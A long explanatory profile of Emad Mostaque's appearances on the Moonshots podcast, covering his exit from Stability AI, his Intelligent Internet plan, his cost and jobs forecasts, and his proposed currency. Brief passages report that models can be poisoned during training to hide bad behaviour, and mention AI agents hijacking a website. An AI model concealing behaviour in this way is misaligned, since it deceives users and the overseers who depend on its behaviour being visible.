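# Emad Mostaque's appearances on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis

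## Who is Emad Mostaque, and how did he become a regular on Moonshots?

Emad Mostaque is a technology entrepreneur and former hedge fund manager. He founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and ran it until March 2024. He now runs Intelligent Internet, which aims to build AI agents, datasets and protocols for public use. Since December 2022 he has appeared on at least 24 episodes of *Moonshots*, Peter Diamandis's technology podcast. He first came on as an interview guest to explain a hit product. By late summer 2026 he was appearing on the show's news panel, sometimes twice in a week, to discuss who should own AI, what it will do to wages and whether humanity will survive it.

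Mostaque was born in Jordan and grew up in Bangladesh and the UK. Liron Shapira introduced him on his podcast *Doom Debates* as an Oxford-educated mathematician. The fullest account of his years at Stability AI is a Fortune investigation by Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*. For its first two years, they write, the company survived on what Mostaque could raise from family, friends and small investors. In August 2022 it unveiled Stable Diffusion, which turns a typed description into a picture. About ten days after the test launch, the New York hedge fund Coatue emailed him, and ten days later he had an offer. The round closed on September 19 with $101 million from Coatue, the venture firm Lightspeed and others. It valued the company at $1 billion, compared with about $12 million for the median startup at that stage.

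The promise of openness attracted them. Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters (the numbers a model learns from data) and run it. A fully "open source" model also includes the code and training data, though people on the podcast often use the term loosely.

They use the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, even more loosely. It means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In June 2026 *Moonshots* ran an interview with the futurist Ray Kurzweil under the title "Why AGI Is Close but Not Here Yet". Three months later, with Mostaque on the panel, the headline was that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believed AGI had arrived. Listeners also need to know the term p(doom), which means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Mostaque puts his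 at 50%.

That number is awkward for this show, because Diamandis sees keeping people hopeful as half of his job and keeping them informed as the other half. He has a medical degree and founded Singularity University, the Abundance Summit, a paid annual conference, and the XPRIZE foundation, which runs prize competitions for technical breakthroughs. He launched the podcast in October 2022, as *Moonshots & Mindsets*, to "orient an entire generation to solve the world's biggest problems". In its standing description, listed in Metacast's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* (2025), the show promises to track the future of technology and invites listeners to join a mission "to uplift humanity". In Moonshots LIVE's *An invitation from befores & afters*, the organisers of the brand's September 2026 live event described optimism as "a decision, not a feeling" and blamed stories of ruined cities on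 a failure of imagination.

### The appearances

Mostaque first appeared on Moonshots in the show's third month. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* lists the dates up to 2024, and Metacast and the podcast directory moon.fm list most of the later ones.

| Episode | Released | Format and length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 Dec 2022 | Interview, 1 h 44 min | Hollywood, ownership of AI-made work, business disruption |
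| 36 | 6 Apr 2023 | Interview on Twitter Spaces, 1 h 10 min | The petition to halt AI training |
| 39 | 20 Apr 2023 | Summit panel with Andrew Ng and Alexandr Wang, 49 min | Skills and business after AI |
| 55 | 20 Jul 2023 | Interview, 1 h 46 min | Journalism, Hollywood, medical diagnosis |
| Unnumbered | 22 Nov 2023 | Interview on X Spaces, 54 min | Who will govern AGI |
| 93 | Between 26 Mar and 18 Apr 2024 | Interview | His exit from Stability AI |
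| 96 | 18 Apr 2024 | Summit panel with Ray Kurzweil, Mo Gawdat and Tristan Harris, 30 min | Who will control AI |
| 114 | 13 Aug 2024 | Interview, 2 h 3 min | His paper "How to Think About AI" |
| 184 | Jul 2025 | With Dave Blundin and Salim Ismail | His plan for Intelligent Internet |
| 211 | 26 Nov 2025 | News panel, 1 h 29 min | Claude Opus 4.5, the White House's Genesis Mission |
| 214 | 9 Dec 2025 | News panel, 2 h 1 min | The US, China and trust |
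| 217 | 19 Dec 2025 | Panel, 1 h 10 min | Predictions for 2026 |
| 238 | 17 Mar 2026 | Live panel at the summit, 1 h 33 min | GPT 5.4, jobs, the value of capital |
| 262 | 6 Jun 2026 | News panel, 2 h 5 min | Anthropic's share listing, Trump's AI order |
| 272 | 19 Jul 2026 | News panel, 2 h 7 min | The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| 283 | 27 Aug 2026 | News panel, 2 h 18 min | Whether progress is slowing, cheap Chinese models |
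| 282 | 29 Aug 2026 | News panel, 2 h 20 min | OpenAI's pause on frontier training |
| 286 | 5 Sep 2026 | News panel, 2 h 25 min | GPT-6 Astra, a ban on superintelligence |
| 287 | 9 Sep 2026 | News panel, 2 h 23 min | Huang on AGI, OpenAI agents hijacking a website |
| 288 | 11 Sep 2026 | News panel, 2 h 44 min | Whether to slow AI down |

He is also on EP 52 (late June or early July 2023), EP 97 and 98 (both between 18 April and 2 May 2024) and EP 199 (between July and November 2025). He may well have been on more, because the show's descriptions do not always name everyone who takes part.

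### From interview to panel

Through 2024, Mostaque's episodes were usually one-on-one conversations with Diamandis. In EP 114, they spent two hours on just one of his papers and its consequences for AI safety. The exceptions were recordings from the summit stage, where he shared about half an hour with several other guests.

The show's panel developed alongside its interviews. Salim Ismail, a strategist who was founding executive director of Singularity University, was already doing news episodes with Diamandis in November 2022 and was a regular by 2024. The panel also came to include Dave Blundin, who runs the investment firm Link Ventures, and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist who founded a company called Reified. By November 2025 all three were on most of the news episodes. The show calls them "the mates". Mostaque's July 2025 appearance combined the two formats. *Moonshots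 EP 184* (2025), a set of listener's notes, describes him presenting his master plan at length to Diamandis, Blundin and Ismail together. From EP 211 on, he mostly comments on the week's news as a fifth panelist. The cast still varies. In June 2026, according to Metacast's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, he was on and Ismail was not.

By a rough estimate, Mostaque now gets less time per episode but appears far more often. An even split of EP 114 between two people gives each about an hour, and a guest normally gets more than half. An even split of EP 286 among five people gives each 29 minutes. Diamandis recorded five episodes with him between August 20 and September 10, 2026, totaling twelve hours and ten minutes. An even fifth of that is nearly two and a half hours, more than any one interview gave him. The audience is also large, with about 321,000 views for the Kimi K3 episode, according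 to the transcript page *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment* (2026).

The episodes leave little time for long arguments. The description of EP 286 lists six topics, from a reasoning benchmark to Tesla's robotaxi to the proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at almost everything). That is 24 minutes a topic, or about five minutes per person. A speaker can state a thesis about the end of wage labour in that time, but can't defend it against someone who has read the economics. EP 288 is the notable exception, with nearly three hours built around whether to slow down.

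In theory, the panel also allows for more challenge, since it adds three people who can object, one of them a computer scientist. But they are not outsiders, since Blundin runs a fund with Diamandis, which the two advertise in the show notes, and Ismail wrote a book with him. The guests with the most obvious reasons to push back appeared earlier and had little time. Tristan Harris, founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a long-standing critic of the tech industry, shared thirty minutes in 2024 with Mostaque, two other guests and the host.

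### Two accounts of a resignation

Mostaque resigned from Stability AI on March 23, 2024. Days later, in episode 93, he told Diamandis that he had left because he was not suited to running a company's operations and was worried about power over AI becoming concentrated. He gave Fortune similar reasons by email, writing that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business" and that he was moving on to decentralized AI.

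Fortune's version starts more than a year earlier and includes much more conflict. Mathews and Garfinkle spoke to 20 people, including Stability investors and former employees of Stability and Coatue, and reviewed hundreds of pages of documents. They report that by the end of January 2023, the Coatue partner on Stability's board was telling the company to find a new chief executive. Former staff described a business with "literally no structure", where a team might work on a marketing strategy one day and something unrelated the next. Mostaque responded that a defined business strategy would have been "weird" for a deep-tech company at that stage, though he admitted to some poor choices of leaders.

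Investors then asked him to raise more money, but he could not find willing backers. One former employee recalled that he promised prospective backers a set of confidential company documents within two weeks and missed the deadline. Mostaque says existing and strategic investors who asked for access got it. In June 2023 Forbes published allegations that he had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. The company's cash was dwindling as its computing bills rose. Lightspeed told the company that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before. By autumn Lightspeed and Coatue had both left the boardroom, and on October 24 Coatue sent a letter demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company explore a sale.

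Mostaque stayed for another five months. He told Fortune that he held a majority of the votes and that there was no mechanism to remove him. Meanwhile, executives and staff kept leaving for various reasons. Ed Newton-Rex, the head of the audio model, left because he objected to the company's position on copyright.

Much of this comes from anonymous sources, several of whom had lost money or jobs. The October letter is better supported, since Bloomberg reported it first and Fortune confirmed it separately. The two stories are also more compatible than they look. Mostaque concedes that he was a poor manager, which is most of what his former staff complained about. If he had voting control, nobody could fire him, so in the narrow sense he did choose to go. But he chose to go when his main backers openly opposed him and a leaked vote of no confidence complicated any attempt to raise money. His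 stated worry about concentrated power may be sincere and still be a small part of why he left that week.

His explanation on *Moonshots* doesn't address why Lightspeed found the numbers inconsistent, or why money was short less than a year after a $101 million round. Coatue had also asked for details of what the company paid Mostaque, two colleagues and his wife, Zehra Qureshi, who was an executive there, and wanted non-executive directors to approve any further bonuses. Mostaque told *Fortune* that the board had always approved such payments. It was fair to ask how he had governed his own company, since his next project was about who should govern AI.

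The show had passed up similar chances before. EP 55 came out the month after the Forbes story, and its description says the episode covers how AI could improve truth in journalism but does not mention the story. The X Spaces conversation on who will govern AGI appeared four weeks after Coatue's letter, and its description identifies Mostaque only as Stability's founder and chief executive.

### Host and guest

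Mostaque's relationship with Diamandis extends beyond interviews. Diamandis has put him on stage at the Abundance Summit in at least three years: 2023, 2024 and 2026. The description of the 2024 panel includes Mostaque in the conference's "AI faculty", and Abundance Summit's *Moonshots Podcast Live Episode* (2026) lists him with the host and the three regulars. Mostaque also says that he and Diamandis are building SAGE, a policy project, with Saudi Arabia's Future Investment Initiative, whose conferences have been the source of several *Moonshots* episodes.

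The podcast has promoted each of Mostaque's ventures. Its show notes directed listeners to Stable Diffusion in 2022 and, in August 2024, to Schelling AI, the company he was then introducing himself with. By 2026 they listed Intelligent Internet, his papers on law and governance, and his book *The Last Economy*. Diamandis is therefore often questioning a collaborator when he asks Mostaque about AI policy, although podcasts promote most guests this way and the promotion does not make what Mostaque says wrong.

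## Why does he want AI to be open and decentralized?

In his 2022 and 2023 appearances on *Moonshots*, Mostaque made a practical case for open models, describing them as shared infrastructure that anyone could build on and small enough to run on a phone or laptop. On October 1, 2022, weeks after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board to suggest releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to do it "before Stability or someone else does", and thought it would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. Willison (2026) quoted the email after it surfaced in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit. The email supports Mostaque's later claim that no big AI company has much interest in providing open AI as a public good.

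By EP 93, days after his resignation, he was making a political argument. He told Diamandis that you can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI. The decentralized AI he proposed instead had three parts: access for everyone, democratic governance of the data that models learn from, and modular systems in place of a single giant one.

In July 2025 he presented a design on EP 184 and made a narrower claim about openness. He said in Moonshots' *Intelligent Internet Vision and AI Disruption* that the AI closest to people has to be open, meaning the AI that teaches their children, manages their health care and advises their governments. "The rest I don't think actually matters that much," he added. He was content to let the big labs build the "genius" models.

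Mostaque wants AI to be open and decentralized because he believes no company deserves to be trusted with it. He also believes that many varied systems are safer than one, that open training data makes models safer, and that cheap local models will be good enough.

### Trust, variety and open data

When a host asked whether he trusted today's language models to put users ahead of profit, Mostaque answered "Of course not." He expects companies to sell influence over what their models recommend, down to the brand of beer. He also expects people to hand over more and more of their thinking to systems that know them better than they know themselves.

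The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't by itself justify open models, since hospitals buy plenty of closed equipment that regulators inspect. Local control also has problems. A host said Texas had banned telemedicine under pressure from doctors. Mostaque replied that the American operator of his network would decide what to allow, but that people could still download the code and run it themselves. This is probably the best argument for openness, because it gives people an alternative when a company or government fails them.

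Mostaque argues for variety because most language models learn from much the same data. He said a single attack could therefore compromise them all at once, and compared this to the Stuxnet worm, which spread widely before sabotaging nuclear equipment. Variety would help against such an attack, but not when one bad system is enough to do the damage. If each of 1,000 independent systems had a 0.1% chance of starting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

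Mostaque has conceded something close to this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, a podcast interview from late 2024, he said that when it came to runaway AI, he worried less about the labs than about "some of the decentralized stuff", such as agents that can rent their own computing power. His plan is also fairly uniform. He wants everyone to use the same software, with its code frozen as soon as it is good enough, and hopes it will become a standard as VHS did. Countries would add their own data, but a flaw in the shared base would affect all of them.

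As for training data, he told The Cognitive Revolution that downloadable weights are not enough. Someone can poison a model during training so that it hides bad behaviour, and nobody had worked out a defence. Publishing the data lets outsiders look for problems, though they may not find them. Mostaque said in 2026 that a model trained on another model's output can absorb the other model's biases, and "you won't even know".

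This is a problem for his own medical model, which his team built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He had said of Qwen that nobody had "any idea what's inside that". In EP 184 he said the team was using the medical model to create a dataset for training a successor from scratch. Anyone could read that dataset, but they might not notice Qwen's influence on it.

### How Intelligent Internet is meant to work

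The company published its plan on July 24, 2025, and *Why Sovereign AI Feels Like Rooftop Solar* (Rogers, 2025) covered it the same day. Mostaque's *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* divides the system into three layers: a personal layer on people's own devices, a culture layer for each country, and a shared ledger underneath.

Suppose a parent wants help teaching a child fractions. Under Mostaque's universal basic AI proposal, the parent already has a free personal agent that runs under a key only the parent holds. The agent drafts a plan and passes it to a second agent, which splits the work among specialists. They coordinate through Common Ground, a protocol that records each step so someone can check it later. For each task, the agent can use a small model on the phone, call a larger one nearby or, if the parent allows it, pay for a proprietary model.

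The larger model nearby would belong to a "state champion", a local AI utility owned by its citizens. In 2025 Mostaque still called these "national champions". Each would run a large computing cluster and have to give its citizens a daily quota of free AI. He said on Moonshots that a country could train and update a model on its own data with a 72-chip Nvidia machine, and that six to twelve people could assemble the cultural part of that data.

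Those national datasets would be open. Software would remove duplicates, human reviewers would check samples and licences, and the champions would record a digital fingerprint of each dataset on the ledger, so anyone could tell if someone had altered it. The policy engine, SAGE, is supposed to let governments simulate a law before they pass it. The champions would earn a new currency for useful computing.

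Control would be fairly concentrated at first. The network is due to launch with twelve champions, and its guarantees hold only while less than a third of the stake is dishonest or offline. If all twelve held equal stakes, four could break those guarantees. The founding champions would also control the treasury early on. Mostaque told Moonshots that the ledger would be "credibly neutral" rather than fully decentralized. When asked who would choose the first problems for the project to fund, he said "We're just deciding", though he was open to suggestions. The whitepaper doesn't specify how much each champion must stake or how much it loses for cheating, and those amounts matter a lot if the champions are to police each other.

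### What has been delivered

Mostaque promised a full open release in September 2026. In EP 184, he had estimated that the complete system would take about 18 months to build and that a free app to check every medical decision would "hopefully" take a year. It is unclear whether the September release arrived on time. Intelligent Internet's own lists, *Augmented Intelligence* and *The Blog*, show how far the company had got by May 2026.

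| Part of the plan | Listed by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personal agents | II-Agent v1, released for general use, and a chat version |
| Common Ground | An open framework, followed by a core coordination protocol |
| Open datasets | II-Commons, in beta, with tools for searching scientific papers |
| Medical AI | Models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the larger as a preview |
| SAGE | A description of a framework |
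| State champions | None |

Mostaque announced SAGE in October 2025 at the Future Investment Initiative's conference, alongside Diamandis, who sits on the initiative's board. Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Beta Now Open* described II-Agent as part of the company's "Sovereign AI stack" and a first step toward SAGE.

II-Agent is a working product with open code. The company reported a score of 61.8% on Terminal Bench, a test of completing tasks through a computer's command line. But the hosted chat version launched with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the hosted II-Commons ran on Google's Gemini 3. Although the design allows agents to call proprietary models, people who use these services depend on the few companies that Mostaque wants to free them from. By spring 2026, the company's newest posts were about physics papers, long-running agents and a tool for making short films.

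### The medical model

Mostaque's favourite evidence that small models are good enough is II-Medical, which has 8 billion parameters. In EP 184 he said that it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and outperformed ChatGPT. He gave its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well a model answers health questions, as 48% and later as 47%, compared with 46% for GPT-4.5, 40% for the then-current ChatGPT and 15% for human doctors.

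The published scores are a little lower. The first version got 40%, which Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B* described as comparable to GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's o1. The later version got 46.8%, according to Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B-1706*, about the same as a Google medical model more than three times its size. So 47% is fair, and impressive for such a small model. Whether it "outperforms ChatGPT" depends on which ChatGPT model it is compared with. OpenAI's o3, which paying users already had, scored 60% when the benchmark came out in May 2025.

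The comparison with doctors is much weaker. HealthBench marks written replies against long checklists, so a doctor who gives a short, sensible answer loses points for everything left out, and the test doesn't involve examining patients. Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B-1706 GGUF Models* (2025) warns users that the model is "not suitable for medical use". That is a standard precaution, but it is hard to reconcile with Mostaque's statement that the model was "already above a doctor level".

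### How good were his cost forecasts?

In 2024 Mostaque predicted that the cost of training a model in the class of Meta's Llama would fall a thousandfold in a year, from $10 million to $10,000. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate a thousandfold drop takes about two years and eight months. Epoch's figure covers the cost of using models rather than training them, so the comparison is rough, but Mostaque was almost certainly far too optimistic. In *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment*, the panel cited hobbyists who can now recreate GPT-2, a model from 2019, for 1% of the original cost, a hundredfold drop that took years.

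He did better with his forecast that AI as good as GPT-4 would run on a phone or tablet by 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which needs 16 GB of memory, an amount found in expensive tablets. It roughly matches o3-mini, a model that beats the original GPT-4 at maths and coding. But small models know fewer facts than large ones, so his forecast was nearly, but not completely, right.

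In July 2026 Mostaque told the panel about Bonsai 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that the startup PrismML had compressed to run on a smartphone. PrismML used quantization, which means storing each parameter less precisely. If a parameter can only be minus one, zero or one, it needs about 1.6 bits of memory instead of the usual 16. Mostaque said this shrank the model to 6 GB with a 5% loss of accuracy, and that a more compressed version took up 4 GB with a 15% loss.

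Mostaque predicts that AI as good as the best available will run in 16 GB of memory by the end of 2027. He also bet that quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, will reach its limit at 0.78 bits per parameter. At 0.78 bits each, 16 GB holds about 164 billion parameters, even with nothing else in memory. Kimi K3, the Chinese model the panel had met to discuss, has 2.8 trillion, so the two forecasts together require a model about one-seventeenth its size to be as good as the best available.

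That could happen if he means the frontier of mid-2026, since small models keep catching up with older large ones, but it would be much harder if he means the best models of late 2027. He also expected the cost of intelligence to fall 100-fold. At Epoch's rate, it would fall about 42-fold by the end of 2027, so his forecast is ahead of the trend but not absurdly so.

### Kimi K3 and the panel

His case got its most enthusiastic reception on the show in EP 272, an emergency episode in July 2026. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI (a Chinese company unrelated to the podcast), had gone straight to number one on a web design leaderboard, and the company had promised to release its weights later that month. Diamandis called it an "AI Sputnik moment", and Blundin thought that was an understatement. Wissner-Gross welcomed it as good for businesses that want control over their own AI. Ismail said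 that intelligence "wants to be free" and that attempts to restrain it always fail.

Mostaque described K3 as a manufacturing success. He said its design wasn't especially new, but the company had executed well with older chips and good data, much as Chinese carmakers sell a fully equipped car for a third of the usual price. He compared K3 to Stable Diffusion, which people had adopted because rival image generators had so many restrictions. He didn't think American labs would collapse, and he expected their revenue to keep growing for at least a year because customers pay extra for a supplier they can call when something breaks.

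But K3 is far from the AI Mostaque proposes. Diamandis said that "anyone on Earth" would be able to run it, yet it needs around 2 terabytes of memory, more than a hundred times what a good laptop has. Mostaque had to guess how much data it was trained on. An open-weight model can also spread a government's influence while diluting a company's. Mostaque pointed out that China gains soft power by putting "a Chinese educated brain" into critical systems around the world.

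He also warned the panel that he expected open models capable of cyberattacks within "a quarter or two", which means by January 2027. Chinese models were still fairly weak at hacking, he said, because they had seen little data on software vulnerabilities, but someone who had the data could add it. He saw defence as the only answer and urged talented graduates to found companies that provide it. Diamandis later recommended that listeners react to K3 with hope and excitement rather than fear.

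### Yampolskiy's objection

That same summer, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy debated Mostaque in *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, an episode of the physicist Brian Keating's podcast Into the Impossible. If Mostaque thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, Yampolskiy asked, why "give every psychopath access to the cutting-edge intelligence weapon"?

Supporters of open software usually answer that more people looking at the code will find more of its faults. Yampolskiy accepts this for software like a printer driver. But he argues that nobody understands or controls an independent AI agent, so sharing it gives more people the power to misuse it without making it any safer. He doesn't think testing solves the problem either, because a system that is friendly today can become hostile after it has learned from new data, met bad actors or improved itself.

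"I think I would agree with that, actually," Mostaque replied. He said "it's coming anyway," so people should concentrate on defence, and open models can help with that. He said Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had used an open Chinese model to defend itself against an OpenAI model because the leading American models restrict cybersecurity work.

Keating then asked Mostaque whether he would rather permanently pause all frontier training worldwide or release every frontier model's weights to the public. Mostaque chose the pause without hesitation. He said he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but no longer saw how one could work, because dangerous models now need less computing power than the limits people proposed then.

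The argument that "it's coming anyway" is a reasonable defence of releasing a small medical model, because II-Medical adds almost nothing to what a terrorist can do once anyone can download K3. It is a much worse defence of releasing the most powerful models, because each release brings the danger sooner and takes away time that defenders need. Mostaque estimated that open models were still a quarter or two away from serious hacking ability, and even a delay that short is useful to anyone repairing software.

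Most of the disagreement disappeared when Yampolskiy asked whether Mostaque was building general superintelligences or narrow tools. "They're narrow tools," Mostaque said, meaning competent AI doctors, lawyers and civil servants. "God bless you," said Yampolskiy. That description fits II-Medical but not II-Agent, which Intelligent Internet advertises for research, coding and content creation, and whose abilities depend on the model its user chooses. Yampolskiy, who had just said that he knew nothing about the project, accepted the answer without questioning it.

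## What does he say AI will do to jobs and money?

An AI that is only a competent doctor, lawyer or civil servant could still put many people out of work. Mostaque has warned of this on *Moonshots* since 2023, and his warnings now cover far more people.

At the 2023 Abundance Summit he said the world would need no programmers within five years, according to the listener's notes in Moonshots' *Why AI Matters And How To Deal With The Coming Change*. He made a milder prediction for other professions in Moonshots' *The Most Likely Outcomes of an AI Future with Emad Mostaque* (2023), where he expected AI to assist every lawyer, accountant, engineer and doctor within ten years. By August 2024 he was comparing AI agents to liberal arts graduates that a company could copy endlessly for cents. Moonshots' *Humanoid Robots, the Job Market & Mass Automation* gives his figures at the time as 300 million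 full-time jobs at risk and 97 million new ones.

Mostaque had dropped this consolation by August 2025, when he published *The Last Economy*. In Intelligent Internet's announcement of the book, he wrote that "in the next thousand days or so" machines would think faster, cheaper and better than people, and human cognitive labour would become "a liability". He thinks the main source of economic value has moved from land to labour to capital, and is now moving to intelligence. People could move into new kinds of work after the earlier shifts, but he wrote that this time "there is no next pivot for humanity".

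| When | Where | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EP 52 | No need for programmers | 2028 |
| Jul 2023 | EP 55 | AI assists all knowledge workers | 2033 |
| Aug 2024 | EP 114 | Companies use AI fully or go out of business | End of the decade |
| Aug 2025 | *The Last Economy* | Human cognitive labour becomes a liability | About May 2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Doom Debates | AI does any screen job better, for about $10 a month | Spring 2027 to spring 2028 |

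In 2023 he gave programmers until 2028, and he now gives roughly the same deadline to everyone who works at a screen.

### The thousand days

Mostaque says he published the book 1,000 days after the release of ChatGPT, so his next 1,000-day window runs from August 26, 2025, to May 22, 2028. In The Tea with Myriam François' *The Last Economy* (2025), a November podcast interview, the host described the deadline as the point after which nobody could slow AI down or control it. He corrected her and said the window was about people's economic value.

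When she asked where the 1,000-day figure came from, he said he had extrapolated from trends such as the length of task an AI can complete, which had gone from about 10 seconds to seven hours since the start of the year. That is a 2,500-fold increase, or one doubling a month. At that rate, within about eight months AI would be doing tasks that take a person a full working year, so the 1,000-day figure doesn't follow from the trend. He probably liked the symmetry with ChatGPT's first 1,000 days. In the book's epilogue, Intelligent Internet's *The Thousandth Day*, he tells readers that the number "no longer matters".

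The epilogue also fits poorly with the claim that people have no other kind of work left to move into. It describes monks at St. Gall in Switzerland who lost their work as copyists to the printing press and became scholars instead, which is the kind of change he had ruled out.

Mostaque presents the book as a unified theory of economics. Its central idea is that the systems that last are those whose internal model of the world is closest to reality, and he borrows the mathematics from generative AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, host Nathan Labenz pointed out that a rock lasts a thousand years without predicting anything. Mostaque replied that the theory covers only complex systems that adapt. He promised to release proofs and code in stages, and invited readers to check the theory with a chatbot in the meantime. His jobs forecast depends on how good and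 cheap AI gets and how quickly employers adopt it, rather than on the theory.

### Who loses work first

Mostaque expects software at a private accounting firm, for example, to read an employee's emails, drafts and chat logs, watch their video calls, and build a digital double that can join a Zoom meeting. In November 2025 he put the cost at about $1,000 a year, falling quickly to $100. By spring 2026 he put it at $10 a month in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, a conversation with Shapira.

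The firm doesn't sack anyone at first, because people dislike firing their colleagues. But when a junior accountant leaves, it doesn't hire a graduate as a replacement. Then a recession gives it a reason to cut staff, and when business recovers it adds AI workers instead of rehiring. Meanwhile, it has to compete with new firms that never had many employees.

He thinks public bodies will move much more slowly, because unions protect their staff and public bodies don't have to beat a competitor. He even expects public employment to grow. He expects AI to affect physical work later, because factories have to build the robots first. He guessed that they would be making 100 million robots a year within a few years, each costing about $1.50 an hour to run. He makes exceptions for work where customers want a human, such as Taylor Swift's, and thinks his family's village in Bangladesh will hardly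 be affected.

The $10 figure is doubtful. Mostaque also told Shapira that his own company pays thousands of dollars a month for Anthropic's Opus model for its engineers. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, an agent that costs $1,000 a month today would cost $10 in about 22 months. But a law firm whose rivals use the newest models may not want a two-year-old model.

### Why he thinks the economy breaks

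Mostaque says Henry Ford paid his workers enough to buy his cars. Wages let workers buy what companies made, so owners needed workers both as labor and as customers. If AI does the work, owners can produce without paying wages, and the people who used to earn them can't buy the products.

Mostaque thinks central banks will also lose their main tool. Cutting interest rates normally lets companies borrow cheaply and hire more people, but he expects them to rent more AI instead, so the cut would do nothing for the unemployed. He also argues that GDP will mislead governments. If a free AI tutor replaces a $50 lesson, measured output falls by $50, even if the child learns just as much.

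He is right about GDP, but the argument about demand has a gap. When a firm replaces a $60,000 employee with a $120 subscription, the $59,880 it saves goes to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices, and either group can spend or invest it. Total demand collapses only if they hoard the money. Mostaque told Shapira that GDP "will most certainly go up". The problem is who gets the income, because a person with no wages and no shares gains only from the lower prices.

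In Moonshots' *Meta Buys Moltbook, GPT 5.4, and Fruitfly Brain Upload* (2026), Mostaque rejected the obvious remedy of taxing the profits and paying people from the proceeds. He said that the maths "doesn't work from taxation" and that he had a paper coming. He could argue that competition will make AI so cheap that its makers have little profit to tax. But he also told Shapira that the winners would probably include regulated industries that get rid of their workers and become more profitable, and governments can tax those profits.

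### Money for being human

Today, commercial banks create most money when they make loans, by adding the amount to the borrower's account. Mostaque wants new money to go to people first, "for being human". AI agents would then earn it by selling to people and spend it by buying from them.

His plan starts with a currency called Foundation Coin. Moonshots' *The Plan to Save Humanity From AI*, a summary of EP 184, describes it as a copy of Bitcoin with 99% of the same code and the same limit of 21 million coins. Bitcoin miners earn coins by making computers solve pointless puzzles, whereas the state champions would earn Foundation Coins through "proof of benefit", by giving their citizens free AI. They would sell the coins, and all the proceeds would pay for computing dedicated to problems such as cancer and autism.

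Each champion would issue a local currency pegged to the coin and could hand out that currency as a basic income. Mostaque told Shapira that the local currencies would "come later" and was unsure there would be time for the monetary part of the plan at all. Labenz, summarizing the book, described one currency for scarce physical goods and another for things like software that people can share without using them up.

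Bitcoin shows that a coin with a fixed supply can be worth a lot if enough people expect others to want it, but that makes it a speculative investment and a poor thing to tie people's grocery money to. The peg would also be hard to keep. If a champion pays 10 million citizens the equivalent of $500 a month, it issues $60 billion of local money a year and needs enough coins in reserve for everyone who wants to swap. Because the supply of coins is limited and the payments continue every month, either the coin's price has to keep rising or the champion has to take local money back, for instance through fees. A government could create steady demand for the local money by accepting it for taxes, but it could just as well pay its citizens in dollars or pounds.

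It is also unclear what AI agents would buy from people. If human thinking becomes a liability, as Mostaque predicts, they won't pay for it.

Measuring benefit is even harder. Any computer can check a Bitcoin puzzle almost instantly, but it can't so easily check whether a tutoring session helped a child. Shapira asked whether someone could earn coins by babysitting for a neighbour. "Eventually," Mostaque said. "At the start, it's just pure computation." Computation is easy to count, but rewarding it pays a champion for running its chips whether or not anyone is better off. Once the system rewards benefit instead, someone has to judge that benefit, and the champions would have an obvious interest in how it is judged.

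### How is the forecast doing?

In spring 2026, Shapira asked whether the US unemployment rate, which had been 4.4% in February, would reach at least 6.4% by April 2028. Mostaque said it would, and that it would be at least another five points higher for young graduates. He wouldn't endorse Shapira's own guess of 13%, because he expected the Trump administration to do everything it could to prevent that. Shapira said he had already lost $200 on a similar bet from 2023.

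Unemployment has since fallen to 4.0% in November, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Reaching 6.4% would take a rise of 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 4.1 million more unemployed people in a labour force of about 170 million. That is roughly 240,000 a month for the 17 months left.

Layoffs are far below that pace. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend, so some of the money companies borrow for AI is paying for new jobs for now.

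The count could be too high, because some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as the Wharton professor Peter Cappelli has argued. It could also be too low, because nobody counts the graduates whom companies never hired, and they matter most to Mostaque's forecast. HRD America also reported that hiring had stalled. Mostaque expects to see that first, but hiring can stall for many other reasons.

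His predictions about what AI can do have been much more accurate. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, the kind of screen-and-keyboard work that Mostaque says will go first. It measured how often the agents' work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on November 9, 2026.

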